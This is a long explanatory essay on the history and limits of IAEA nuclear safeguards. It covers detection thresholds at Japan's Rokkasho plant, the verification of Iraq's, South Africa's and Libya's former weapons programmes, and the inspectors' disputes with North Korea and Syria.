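The IAEA has acknowledged that accounting alone cannot give a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity at these plants. It adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could achieve. Kuperman and colleagues argue that this lowers the standard until the existing system can meet it. They want governments to stop building or expanding such plants, especially in states that might want weapons, until safeguards improve.

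In a 2009 report, Johnson accepted the arithmetic, putting the uncertainty at a plant of Rokkasho's size at about 80 kg, but argued that the agency therefore needed additional measures, many of which inspectors could carry out during random visits at short notice. A plant manager who does not know when inspectors will arrive has to keep any concealment in place all the time. Kuperman and colleagues reply that, as of 2014, the agency had not put these measures into practice.

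Defenders of the system also point out that a state would still need somewhere to turn stolen plutonium into metal and shape it for a bomb. The IAEA looks for such sites across the whole country. Where the agency has found no sign of hidden nuclear work, it may reduce some checks at declared plants. Its advisory group judged the overall safeguards criteria "basically sound" in 2004.

Critics of this reasoning rightly object that the reduced checks make sense only if inspectors would find a hidden workshop. If they would not, the agency has given up some protection at the declared plant for nothing. A state might also send the material to another country.

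Neither side can reliably estimate the whole system's chance of catching a diverter. The 6% chance of an alarm is for the yearly balance alone, so the overall chance must be higher, perhaps much higher. Cochran estimated in 2005 that, unless someone informed on it, a state with a large declared plant could take one significant quantity in about a month without detection. But this estimate was based on the same kind of accounting error and did not separately account for cameras or seals. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, had difficulty obtaining data on how well the agency met its own detection goals. A government thinking about cheating could not calculate its chances either, and that uncertainty may deter it.

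### Rokkasho in 2026

Rokkasho would be a much harder test of these methods than Japan's idle plants are now. Its builders planned to finish it in 1997, but by May 2026 they had postponed completion 27 times, according to *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (Jiji Press, 2026). The official deadline is the end of March 2027, but the prefecture's governor says completion will definitely be delayed again. In September 2026 Japan's nuclear regulator was still telling the operator to work towards an amended design application.

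Rokkasho's operator expects to separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of the fiscal year that begins in April 2027, and 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). With an uncertainty of 1%, the detection threshold would be about 20 kg for the first batch and about 105 kg a year by 2030. At full capacity, the plant would separate 6.6 tonnes a year, according to the utilities' figure cited in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023), and the threshold would be about 217 kg.

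Outsiders may find it harder to follow what happens at Japan's plutonium plants. Starting with its figures for the end of 2022, Japan has reported the combined holdings of its two plant operators instead of listing each facility separately. Matsukubo criticises this change in *Reference Material*, a note for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center in Tokyo. IAEA inspectors still receive the detailed accounts, but at Tokai, public disclosure got the operator to open the gloveboxes after the IAEA's own request had failed.

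## Iraq, South Africa and Libya: hidden programmes and their verified end

Most of the weapons work in Iraq, South Africa and Libya took place at sites inspectors had never visited, whereas at Rokkasho they know about the plutonium but struggle to measure it. Routine safeguards uncovered none of the three programmes, as Wing and Simpson point out in *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, their study of how inspectors later checked that such programmes had ended. Iraq's programme came to light after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War, while South Africa and Libya disclosed theirs.

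### What Iraq declared and what it hid

Iraq signed the NPT in 1968 and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, where the most sensitive material was highly enriched uranium fuel for research reactors.

In 1976 Iraq bought a larger research reactor from France. Israel bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start up, because the Israeli government expected Iraq to make weapons plutonium in it. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Iraqi scientists had estimated its maximum output at 2 kg of plutonium a year. Israeli estimates were about four times as high, or one significant quantity a year.

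After the bombing, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who led this work, later told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the attack. He may have overstated this, since Iraqi scientists were already studying enrichment before 1981. But the bombing did help shift Iraq's effort from a reactor that would have been open to inspectors to plants they did not know existed.

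The secret programme cost more than $1 billion and tried five ways of enriching uranium. The details below are from Albright.

| Method | Iraq's aim | Position by the 1991 war |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Two plants, each making 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year | First plant at least a year behind schedule |
| Gas centrifuges | 1,000 machines making 10 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year | A few years from a working plant |
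| Chemical enrichment | About 5 tonnes a year of uranium at 4 to 8%, as feed for the electromagnetic plants | Approaching the pilot stage |
| Gaseous diffusion | Low-enriched feed for the electromagnetic plants | Given low priority after 1987 or 1988 |
| Lasers | None stated | Rudimentary |

An electromagnetic separator gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of it. The method is slow and labour-intensive, but Iraqi engineers could build the prototypes themselves, and the main equipment was not on export-control lists. Iraq depended heavily on German businessmen and experts for the centrifuges.

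Some of the hidden work took place close to the inspectors, at Tuwaitha. Scientists there secretly separated about five grams of plutonium in three batches, according to the agency's reports on Iraq, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) excerpted in *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. That is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, so even perfect accounting designed to detect one bomb's worth of plutonium would have missed it.

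### How close Iraq came, and the plan to take the reactor fuel

Iraq told inspectors that it formally decided in 1988 to build nuclear weapons and meant to have the first by the summer of 1991. Its enrichment plants could not have met that date. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its first electromagnetic plant was not expected to produce 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium before 1992, even if everything worked and Iraq could find low-enriched uranium to feed it. Feeding it natural uranium would have pushed the date back to 1993 or later.

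Iraq could build a weapon sooner only by using the reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. In mid-August 1990 the leadership ordered a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from this fuel, enrich part of it further, and build one weapon within six months. The work was several months behind schedule when allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. Albright thinks Iraq was unlikely to have finished a device before the summer or the end of 1991. A missile warhead would have taken much longer, because the design was about 120 cm across and had to be 70 to 80 cm to fit the missile.

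Inspectors found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. The material it had in quantity was imported reactor fuel. Some accounts make Iraq's own production look more advanced than it was. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says Iraq had roughly 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium and cites experts who thought it might have been less than a year from a test.

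Inspectors could probably have detected the theft of that fuel. They could count it piece by piece, as at Japan's power stations, and Iraq's six-month schedule left time for an inspection. It is less clear that the risk of detection would have deterred Iraq. It had just invaded Kuwait, was already under United Nations sanctions and faced a foreign army gathering on its border, so being caught breaking nuclear rules would have added relatively little to the pressure on its leaders.

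### Why the agency missed the rest

When governments negotiated the model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements in the early 1970s, South Africa tried to limit safeguards to declared material. The other delegations refused because a state could cheat by leaving material out of its declaration, as Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022) recounts. In practice, however, the IAEA came to focus almost entirely on declared material.

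Findlay (2021), in *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, attributes much of this to the agency's working culture, by which he means the assumptions staff shared about how to do the job. Rudolf Rometsch, the first head of the safeguards department, recalled that the 1970 negotiations had left something close to a "taboo" on looking for secret sites. Laura Rockwood, who joined the legal office in 1985, was surprised to find colleagues there who believed that the agency could not use special inspections to investigate suspected undeclared work. The agency may request these inspections, in addition to routine ones, when its information is inadequate.

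Several practices kept the assumption in place. Member states in effect nominated the inspectors, who were not chosen for investigative skill and received little training in the early years. Many were engineers who were more comfortable measuring declared material than speculating about what a state might be hiding. The agency also could not officially use press reports or foreign intelligence in its decisions, so it gave Iraq no extra scrutiny after the Israeli bombing, reports of nuclear smuggling, or Saddam Hussein's public statements about his nuclear ambitions.

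Staff were also reassured because no major violation had come to light before Iraq. This was poor evidence of compliance, because inspectors who checked only declared material were unlikely to find a hidden programme.

Other writers put more weight on what governments had allowed the agency to do. Carlson and colleagues point out that the IAEA had no procedures for finding a programme with no obvious link to declared sites. It could have requested a special inspection, but it had no location to name. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that member states had never given the agency the political support or the money to search for secret plants.

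These explanations are hard to separate because the same governments wrote the rules, supplied the inspectors and shaped the culture. In 1993 Rich Hooper, a safeguards official, spent a couple of weeks with a veteran of the agency trying to find out why safeguards had focused on declared material, and concluded that there was no answer. Culture best explains why staff did not use powers they already had, such as special inspections, and why they asked so few questions about the rest of Tuwaitha. It explains less about why inspectors missed the electromagnetic plant north of Baghdad, since even a more suspicious inspectorate would have needed someone to tell it where to look.

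### Checking what a state leaves out

In February 1992 the Board of Governors reaffirmed that the agency could request a special inspection anywhere in a state with a comprehensive agreement if it had reason to suspect unreported nuclear work. Inspectors now had to check both that a state's declaration was correct, meaning the material matched the accounts, and that it was complete, meaning the accounts left nothing out.

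The right to request a special inspection did not guarantee entry, and North Korea refused one in 1993. That year the IAEA also began a wider review of its methods. Some improvements needed no new legal authority, such as taking swabs at declared sites, arriving unannounced, and comparing a state's reports with satellite images, press articles and intelligence from other governments. States had to give further consent before inspectors could routinely look beyond declared sites, and in 1997 the Board approved a model text for this, the Additional Protocol.

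A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must report, in addition to its nuclear material, every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research and its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places that hold no declared material, usually on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also take environmental samples at other locations to resolve doubts about the declaration.

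These rules would have required Iraq to describe all the buildings at Tuwaitha and report its centrifuge workshops, even before any uranium reached them. Iraq would presumably have lied, but even a false declaration is useful because inspectors can compare it with a satellite photograph, a supplier's invoice or a swab sample.

The Additional Protocol still does not let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Away from nuclear sites, they can generally visit only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and the state may restrict what they see to protect commercial or military secrets.

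The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna told the Board that 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol in force by June 2026, including Guinea and Somalia, which had joined that year. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India have their own protocols, bringing the total to 146. Another 47 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. For these states, the IAEA can say only that it found no diversion of declared material.

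Many of the states without the protocol have no nuclear facilities. Carlson and colleagues counted 63 states with both comprehensive agreements and nuclear facilities in 2020, of which 54 had the protocol in force. Coverage is high, but a state that plans to cheat has the most reason to stay out, so the other nine may matter disproportionately.

Governments still disagree about how far the reforms should go. Since the early 2000s, the IAEA has been moving from a standard checklist for each plant to a plan for each state, based on the ways that state could plausibly get a weapon. In May 2026, Russia's mission to the United Nations said this approach would remain "merely an experiment" until the IAEA's Board receives a full report on it and takes a decision.

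### Dismantling Iraq's programme

The UN Security Council gave inspectors far stronger powers in defeated Iraq than any safeguards agreement provides. Under Resolution 687 of April 1991, Iraq had to declare its nuclear-weapons material and facilities within 15 days and let inspectors destroy or remove them. On 27 April, Iraq declared no nuclear material beyond what it had already reported under safeguards. It listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a plant that made uranium concentrate, but left out the electromagnetic plants, the centrifuge sites and Al Atheer, where it was preparing to develop and build nuclear weapons.

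Inspections began on 15 May. Iraqi crews dug up the electromagnetic equipment they had buried and drove it from place to place to keep it hidden. When inspectors traced it to a military camp, guards held them at the front gate while the trucks left by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. In July Iraq admitted to much more but still denied any work on weapons design.

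In September 1991 inspectors found a large collection of programme documents. Iraqi officials took most of them back by force, held them for about six hours and removed the files on weapons design, but the inspectors had kept enough to prove what Al Atheer was for. Iraq admitted the site's purpose on 21 October.

Inspectors then had buildings with more than 50,000 square metres of floor space blown up and more than 1,900 pieces of equipment destroyed or made unusable. They finished most of this by November 1992. The IAEA also shipped the highly enriched reactor fuel out of Iraq, finishing in February 1994, so Iraq could no longer repeat the plan of August 1990.

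The inspectors learned of this plan only after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former supervisor of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents and 17 tonnes of special steel for centrifuges. So for more than four years, inspectors with extraordinary powers had missed the scheme that would have given Iraq a bomb soonest. *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, gives a count of 573 IAEA inspections between May 1991 and July 1997, not including routine monitoring.

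The failure was less dangerous than it sounds, because by 1995 inspectors had already removed the fuel and destroyed the main plants. They mainly lacked a full history of the programme. Dismantling the known parts of a programme is easier than showing that nothing else exists.

By 1998 the IAEA had a "technically coherent picture" of Iraq's past nuclear programme that largely matched Iraq's own account. It cautioned that finding "no indication" of banned equipment did not prove there was none, and that Iraq had probably kept documents and perhaps some components. It also could not remove the knowledge of Iraq's scientists.

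### The finding before the 2003 invasion

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. In an October 2002 revision of his account, Albright wrote that their absence raised deep concern that Iraq was making steady progress towards a weapon. Iraq's government had lied for years, so the concern was reasonable, but it turned out to be wrong.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, while a separate UN commission under Hans Blix, the agency's former director general, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. They had checked two of the main American claims and found that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably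 for rockets, not centrifuges, and that the documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Their own search after the war also found no revived nuclear programme.

The inspectors were therefore right on the most important point, and they reached their conclusion in about three months by building on years of earlier work, including lists of sites, equipment and people. But the American government did not accept that inspectors could rule out a hidden programme in a country that had once fooled them. The failure before 1991 had damaged the credibility of later inspections, even though the inspectors' methods and powers were by then very different.

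It is harder to say how much inspections had done to keep Iraq from restarting its nuclear weapons programme, because sanctions, air strikes and the loss of foreign suppliers had also made a restart less likely. But inspectors had found and destroyed much that the 1991 bombing had missed.

### South Africa's bombs

South Africa stayed outside the NPT until July 1991, so its weapons programme broke no treaty, and the IAEA had no right to search the country for it. The government had begun planning a nuclear device in 1974. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, counts one device suitable only for an underground test, five complete weapons and an unfinished seventh device. The usual figure of six leaves out the unfinished device. All used a simple design that fired one piece of highly enriched uranium into another.

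South Africa dismantled its bombs in secret and then joined the NPT. It is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and voluntarily given them up. Safeguards had little to do with the decision to disarm. Kelley writes that the weapons served no clear military purpose and had little support from the armed forces. By 1989 the war on South Africa's northern frontier was ending. The government also expected elections and the end of apartheid.

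In September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to check that South Africa's declaration was complete, and the first team arrived in November. The government declared hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium but said nothing about bombs. Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, said in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, that fuel for the country's research reactor could not explain so much uranium. On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, and he invited the agency to check. Perricos said that if the government had not disclosed the weapons, the inspectors would have had to speak up.

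The inspectors had to establish how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever made and whether all of it was still there. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into an enriched product and a waste stream that contains less uranium-235. The calculation is:

uranium-235 in the product = uranium-235 fed in − uranium-235 in the waste − uranium-235 still in the plant

Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain about 700 kg of uranium-235. If the waste is 0.40% uranium-235, it holds about 400 kg, so roughly 300 kg must have gone into the product. If the waste is really 0.45%, only about 250 kg went into the product. An error of 0.05 percentage points therefore changes the estimate by about 50 kg, or two significant quantities.

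Plant records helped to narrow such gaps. The IAEA reported in 1992 that many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require operators to keep them for only five years. The team tested the records at random for consistency and studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica* adds that the work depended on extensive help from the South African authorities, who gave the team access to closed plants and old operating records.

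Even so, the arithmetic alone could not prove that nothing was missing. A calculation from data that South African officials disclosed put the uncertainty in uranium-235 production at 256 kg (two standard deviations), or about ten significant quantities.

The agency therefore also examined the weapons programme itself. About a dozen people worked on the uranium balance, while others visited the former weapons sites to check whether the equipment and the history of each device matched the uranium figures. Only Kelley, an American weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff, had the clearance to study the bomb designs. South Africa said it had already destroyed the weapons components, drawings and software, according to *South Africa: New IAEA Role Developing*, a US government note from the time. Inspectors had to rely on the remaining buildings, machines, records and people. They concluded that South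 Africa's declaration was correct.

By 2004 the IAEA had lost most of its evidence, including virtually all of its detailed records. To keep the work independent, it had shared no detailed findings with member states, so nobody else had a copy. Some records turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

Dismantling the bombs also left some useful technology in place. In 1993 one of the former weapons sites was making magnets of the size and strength used in centrifuges. Kelley suggests that this work may have helped the smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had stolen centrifuge designs in the Netherlands.

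### Libya's disclosure

Libya belonged to the NPT, and inspectors visited its declared research reactor, but it secretly bought centrifuge technology from Khan's network and received drawings and instructions for a bomb. On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes (CNN, *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, 2026). The announcement followed secret talks with Britain and the United States, during which Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in early October.

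Libya did much of its buying after the IAEA had begun its reforms, and inspectors still did not discover it. This is evidence about the limits of a voluntary system more than about the Additional Protocol, because Libya did not sign the protocol until March 2004. Libya was also years from producing material for a weapon. It had not succeeded in enriching uranium, and most of what it owned was imported equipment.

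That made verification fairly simple. Libyan officials showed inspectors the hidden sites and equipment, and the United States flew the bomb drawings and much of the most sensitive equipment out of the country. Inspectors did not have to reconstruct two decades of production, as they had in South Africa, but they had to trace what Libya had bought and from whom. In doing so, they also learned about a network that had sold to other countries.

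### What cooperation made possible

Wing and Simpson conclude that the inspected government's willingness to show that it was complying mattered most to the success of verification, and that technical ability was never decisive in the cases they studied. Inspectors finished reasonably quickly in South Africa and Libya, but took years in Iraq despite having much stronger legal powers there. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Iraq's programme was far larger than Libya's, but size cannot explain why Iraqi officials drove equipment around the country in trucks, or why inspectors learned of the crash programme only after a defection.

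When a government cooperated, inspectors did not have to guess where to look. The government could open a closed plant, find a logbook from 1978 and bring in the engineer who had filled it in. If the logbook did not match a measurement, the engineer could explain why, and inspectors could test the explanation.

Cooperation also changed how people interpreted the remaining gaps in the evidence. Both South Africa and Iraq had destroyed evidence without inspectors present. In South Africa, the IAEA accepted a uranium balance with a large margin of error because the other evidence agreed with it and the government had a strong interest in being believed. In Iraq, similar gaps looked like concealment, a reasonable interpretation after years of false declarations. By 2003 Iraq had no nuclear programme left to hide and was giving inspectors much better access, but it could not produce records it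 had destroyed, and few governments would take its word.

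## North Korea and Syria: suspicion without access

In North Korea and Syria, inspectors gathered good evidence of hidden nuclear work but could not enter the sites they needed to see to be sure. Both governments said the sites were military. North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons. Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, and inspectors reached the fuel made for it only in 2026, after a new government invited them.

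### North Korea's declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea took more than six years. Many outsiders assumed it was delaying because it had something to hide (Findlay 2015, *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*). The IAEA could urge North Korea to hurry but could not find it in breach of the NPT, because the agency checks compliance only with safeguards agreements and the treaty has no compliance procedure of its own.

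The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992. On 4 May North Korea declared its nuclear material and plants, including a small reactor at the Yongbyon complex north of Pyongyang and an unfinished reprocessing plant that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the reprocessing plant was listed, though Findlay writes that the declaration left it out. North Korea said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. It declared about 90 grams, roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity.

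Blix visited the plant in May and asked how North Korea had learned to reprocess. Officials told him they had separated a few grams in an experiment in the mid-1970s and then begun building the large plant without first building a pilot plant.

### How isotopes exposed the extra runs

Inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the liquid waste from making it. They could use the samples to test North Korea's account because plutonium comes in several isotopes, whose proportions depend on how and when the plutonium was made.

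Plutonium-239 is the first plutonium isotope to form in reactor fuel. Some of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the plutonium in fuel irradiated for longer contains a larger share of plutonium-240. Reprocessing leaves traces of plutonium in the waste, but it does not change that share, since the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. The separated plutonium and the traces in waste from the same run should therefore contain the two isotopes in the same proportions.

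North Korea's declared plutonium did not match its declared waste. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the two to gloves from different pairs. Both undeclared plutonium and undeclared waste had to exist somewhere.

Another ratio gives the date of separation. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, with half of it gone after 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero:

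years since separation = 14.3 × log₂(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

The IAEA concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If it had done so only once, all its samples would have given about the same date. The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 in a sample shows when the operator separated the plutonium. In mid-1992, for example, a ratio of 0.10 would indicate separation about two years earlier, in 1990, while 0.05 would indicate 1991 and 0.16 would indicate 1989.

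This kind of evidence is far more sensitive than a yearly plutonium balance. A few specks can show that a declared history is false, but not how much plutonium is missing. Blix told the Council that the undeclared amount might be grams or kilograms.

The missing waste could have narrowed that down, and it was much harder to hide than the plutonium. Blix said a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, one significant quantity would leave 1,600 cubic metres, nearly two-thirds of the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

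### The special inspection that North Korea refused

American satellite images showed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. Two IAEA officials visited one of them in September 1992. Their hosts told them it was a one-storey building, and they saw some military equipment inside. Images taken during its construction showed a lower floor, apparently designed for nuclear waste, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, images from that autumn showed the ground being covered with earth and planted with trees. The site's layout closely resembled that of a waste store inspectors knew from Tuwaitha in Iraq.

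Blix first asked for informal "visits", which he thought North Korea would accept more easily than a special inspection. The agency had rarely used special inspections. The lawyer Laura Rockwood recalled hearing of three before 1991, all at declared sites. Romania requested another in 1992, when its new government found that the old regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. The agency had never demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site against a government's wishes.

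North Korea refused the visits, and on 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites. The agreement, quoted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), allows this extra access only "in agreement with" the state. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors can declare the access essential and urgent. If the state still refuses, inspectors cannot force their way in, but the Board can report that the agency is unable to rule out diversion.

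The Board met behind closed doors on 22 February and saw the satellite images. No government had shared intelligence with the agency in this way before. North Korea's ambassador called the images fakes. Brazil, China, India and Russia opposed ordering North Korea to accept the inspection, according to Findlay, but the Board agreed without a vote that access was essential and urgent. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against and 4 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council.

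The Board made its finding quickly, less than a year after the safeguards agreement took effect, based on samples from a plant that North Korea itself had opened. The samples showed that waste was missing, but the agency needed satellite images from outside sources to see where it might be.

### The Security Council's first response

The Council replied on 8 April with a statement of concern. Its resolution of 11 May "called upon" North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty, because China opposed anything stronger.

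North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, but continued to restrict inspectors. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its small reactor in a way that prevented the IAEA from measuring selected rods. Those measurements could have helped show whether North Korea had already replaced the fuel once, and therefore how much plutonium it might have.

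On 10 June the Board suspended technical assistance to North Korea, except for medical projects. The threat of losing this help had not deterred North Korea, and it left the IAEA three days later.

### What the 1994 deal bought

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its reactor, reprocessing plant and fuel factory, and stop building two larger reactors. In return it would receive fuel oil and two light-water power reactors, and the two countries would move towards normal relations.

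IAEA staff monitored the freeze, but North Korea did not at first have to let them investigate its nuclear past. Mohamed ElBaradei, then an IAEA official and later its director general, objected that this left North Korea in an "automatic state of noncompliance" while the agency was supposed to be applying the country's safeguards agreement. North Korea would have to satisfy the IAEA before it received key parts for the new reactors. The IAEA and North Korea held technical talks until November 2001 but did not settle the questions from 1992.

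The best argument for the deal is the plutonium that North Korea did not make. By a common estimate, the small reactor could produce about 6 kg a year, or about 48 kg (six significant quantities) over the eight years of the freeze. The two larger reactors could have produced many times more. North Korea also did not reprocess the fuel unloaded in 1994, which could have yielded several bombs' worth of plutonium within months. North Korea tested a bomb less than four years after the freeze ended, so the freeze probably held back a programme that was close to success.

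Critics say the deal gave North Korea oil in return for a promise it did not keep. While receiving the oil, North Korea worked on uranium enrichment in places that the inspectors were not watching. In 2011 the IAEA reported evidence that Libya had imported North Korean uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, which indicated that North Korea had a secret plant for making the gas before 2001. North Korea also kept its scientists, its plants and the unloaded fuel, so it could resume making plutonium at short notice.

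Both sides are partly right. North Korea did stop making plutonium at the closed plants, and inspectors living beside them could confirm it. It also never received the new reactors, the largest part of what it was promised. But the deal paused only one route to the bomb, and the United States had hoped to end the whole programme. How much the pause was worth depends on what would have happened without it. If the alternative was war or a resolution that China would have blocked, eight years without new plutonium was worth the oil. The United States gave up too much if firmer pressure in 1994 could have made North Korea open the waste sites, but the Council's weak response in 1993 makes that less likely.

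### Leaving the treaty

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme, and the deal collapsed. That December, North Korea disabled the IAEA's seals and cameras and told the inspectors to leave. It then announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect on 11 January 2003.

The treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea argued that it had served all but one day of this notice in 1993. The IAEA continued to treat the safeguards agreement as binding, and in February 2003 the Board again referred the case to the Security Council, which could not agree on a response.

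Withdrawal would be a serious weakness even without this dispute over dates. A state's safeguards agreement normally lasts only as long as its treaty membership, so a state can build reactors and reprocessing plants under inspection, then give notice and keep them. The three-month notice period is no longer than the time a prepared state might need to turn plutonium in used fuel into bomb components.

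North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions, thirteen and a half years after the Board first reported the case. Inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor another shutdown at Yongbyon under a six-country agreement, but North Korea expelled them in April 2009 and none has been back since.

### Watching from above

The IAEA now follows North Korea's programme mainly through satellite images and published material. This works best for large buildings and for reactors, whose cooling systems release steam and warm water. Enrichment plants are harder to recognise from outside. When North Korea showed one to a group of Americans in 2010, the IAEA had to interview a member of the group, the physicist Siegfried Hecker, and could not confirm what the plant was doing.

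In August 2026 the agency identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images of its construction with state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un. The agency had pictures of the centrifuges only because North Korea chose to publish them. The two-storey building could hold up to 28 cascades, linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. The agency also saw signs that a new annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had started enriching uranium in January.

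On 18 November Rafael Grossi, the director general, told the Board that workers had begun extending the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and had finished the exterior by late October. He said the small reactor was probably still running, in its seventh fuel cycle. In April he had put the arsenal at "a few dozen warheads", according to Daily Sabah's *North Korea expanding ability to build nuclear weapons*. The agency can describe this expansion in some detail but cannot measure any of the material. When its members passed a resolution of concern in September, Kim's sister, Kim Yo-jong, replied that North Korea's nuclear status was "absolute", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

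### Syria's secret reactor

North Korea is also believed to have helped Syria build a reactor in the eastern province of Deir al-Zor. Syria belonged to the NPT and had to give the IAEA the design before construction began. It did not declare the reactor, and the inspectors who visited a small research reactor in Damascus did not know this one existed. Israel bombed the Deir al-Zor reactor in September 2007, when it was nearly complete.

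Israel did not give the IAEA its evidence before the attack and afterwards refused to explain why it had thought the building was a reactor. By the time inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had flattened the site and put up a new building. Syria said the old one had been for missile production and would not let inspectors examine the debris.

Samples from the site still contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli bombs. The particles were good evidence of nuclear work, but inspectors could not check them against a declared history, as they could with the samples from Yongbyon, because Syria had claimed that there was no nuclear material at the site.

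The agency could have requested a special inspection of the site and three other locations it thought were connected. Olli Heinonen, its head of safeguards, favoured one because the investigation was stuck, and Western governments pressed for it at times. ElBaradei refused, saying that there was "no obvious legal basis". Findlay rightly finds this odd, because the agency's information was plainly inadequate after Syria had flattened the site and while it was withholding documents.

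Politics probably mattered more than the law. ElBaradei thought Western governments were reluctant to alienate Syria while trying to draw it away from Iran. According to a leaked American cable, a British adviser told ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, that he could not "slay too many dragons at once", meaning Iran and Syria. At one point Syria refused a routine inspection of its research reactor, and Heinonen said he would need to see strong support for that inspection before believing governments would back a special one.

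Syria might well have refused a special inspection, as North Korea had. But a refusal would have given the Board a clear breach to act on in 2008 or 2009, before the civil war. By not requesting an inspection, the agency avoided a second public defeat but made its strongest formal power look even less usable. It has not requested a special inspection against a state's wishes since 1993.

### A finding without proof

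In May 2011 Amano reported that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. Its size and layout resembled the one at Yongbyon, it had access to cooling water from the Euphrates, and parts of the building made no sense for missile production. One IAEA inspector, Yousry Abushady, who was not assigned to Syria, argued that it could not have been a reactor, but the safeguards department listened to his argument and overruled him.

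On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance for failing to declare the reactor. Only 17 of its 35 members voted in favour, while six voted against, 11 abstained and one was absent. The Board accepted the agency's best assessment in place of proof, which made it harder for a state to escape a finding by destroying the evidence. Russia argued that a reactor that no longer existed could not threaten international peace, and the Security Council took no action.

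### What inspectors found under a new government

In 2024, shortly before he lost power, President Bashar al-Assad allowed the IAEA to take samples at the three related locations. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that samples from one contained a significant number of uranium particles, some of them consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into oxide, a step towards reactor fuel. Syria's new government said it could not explain the particles, and in June 2025 it promised the agency unrestricted access.

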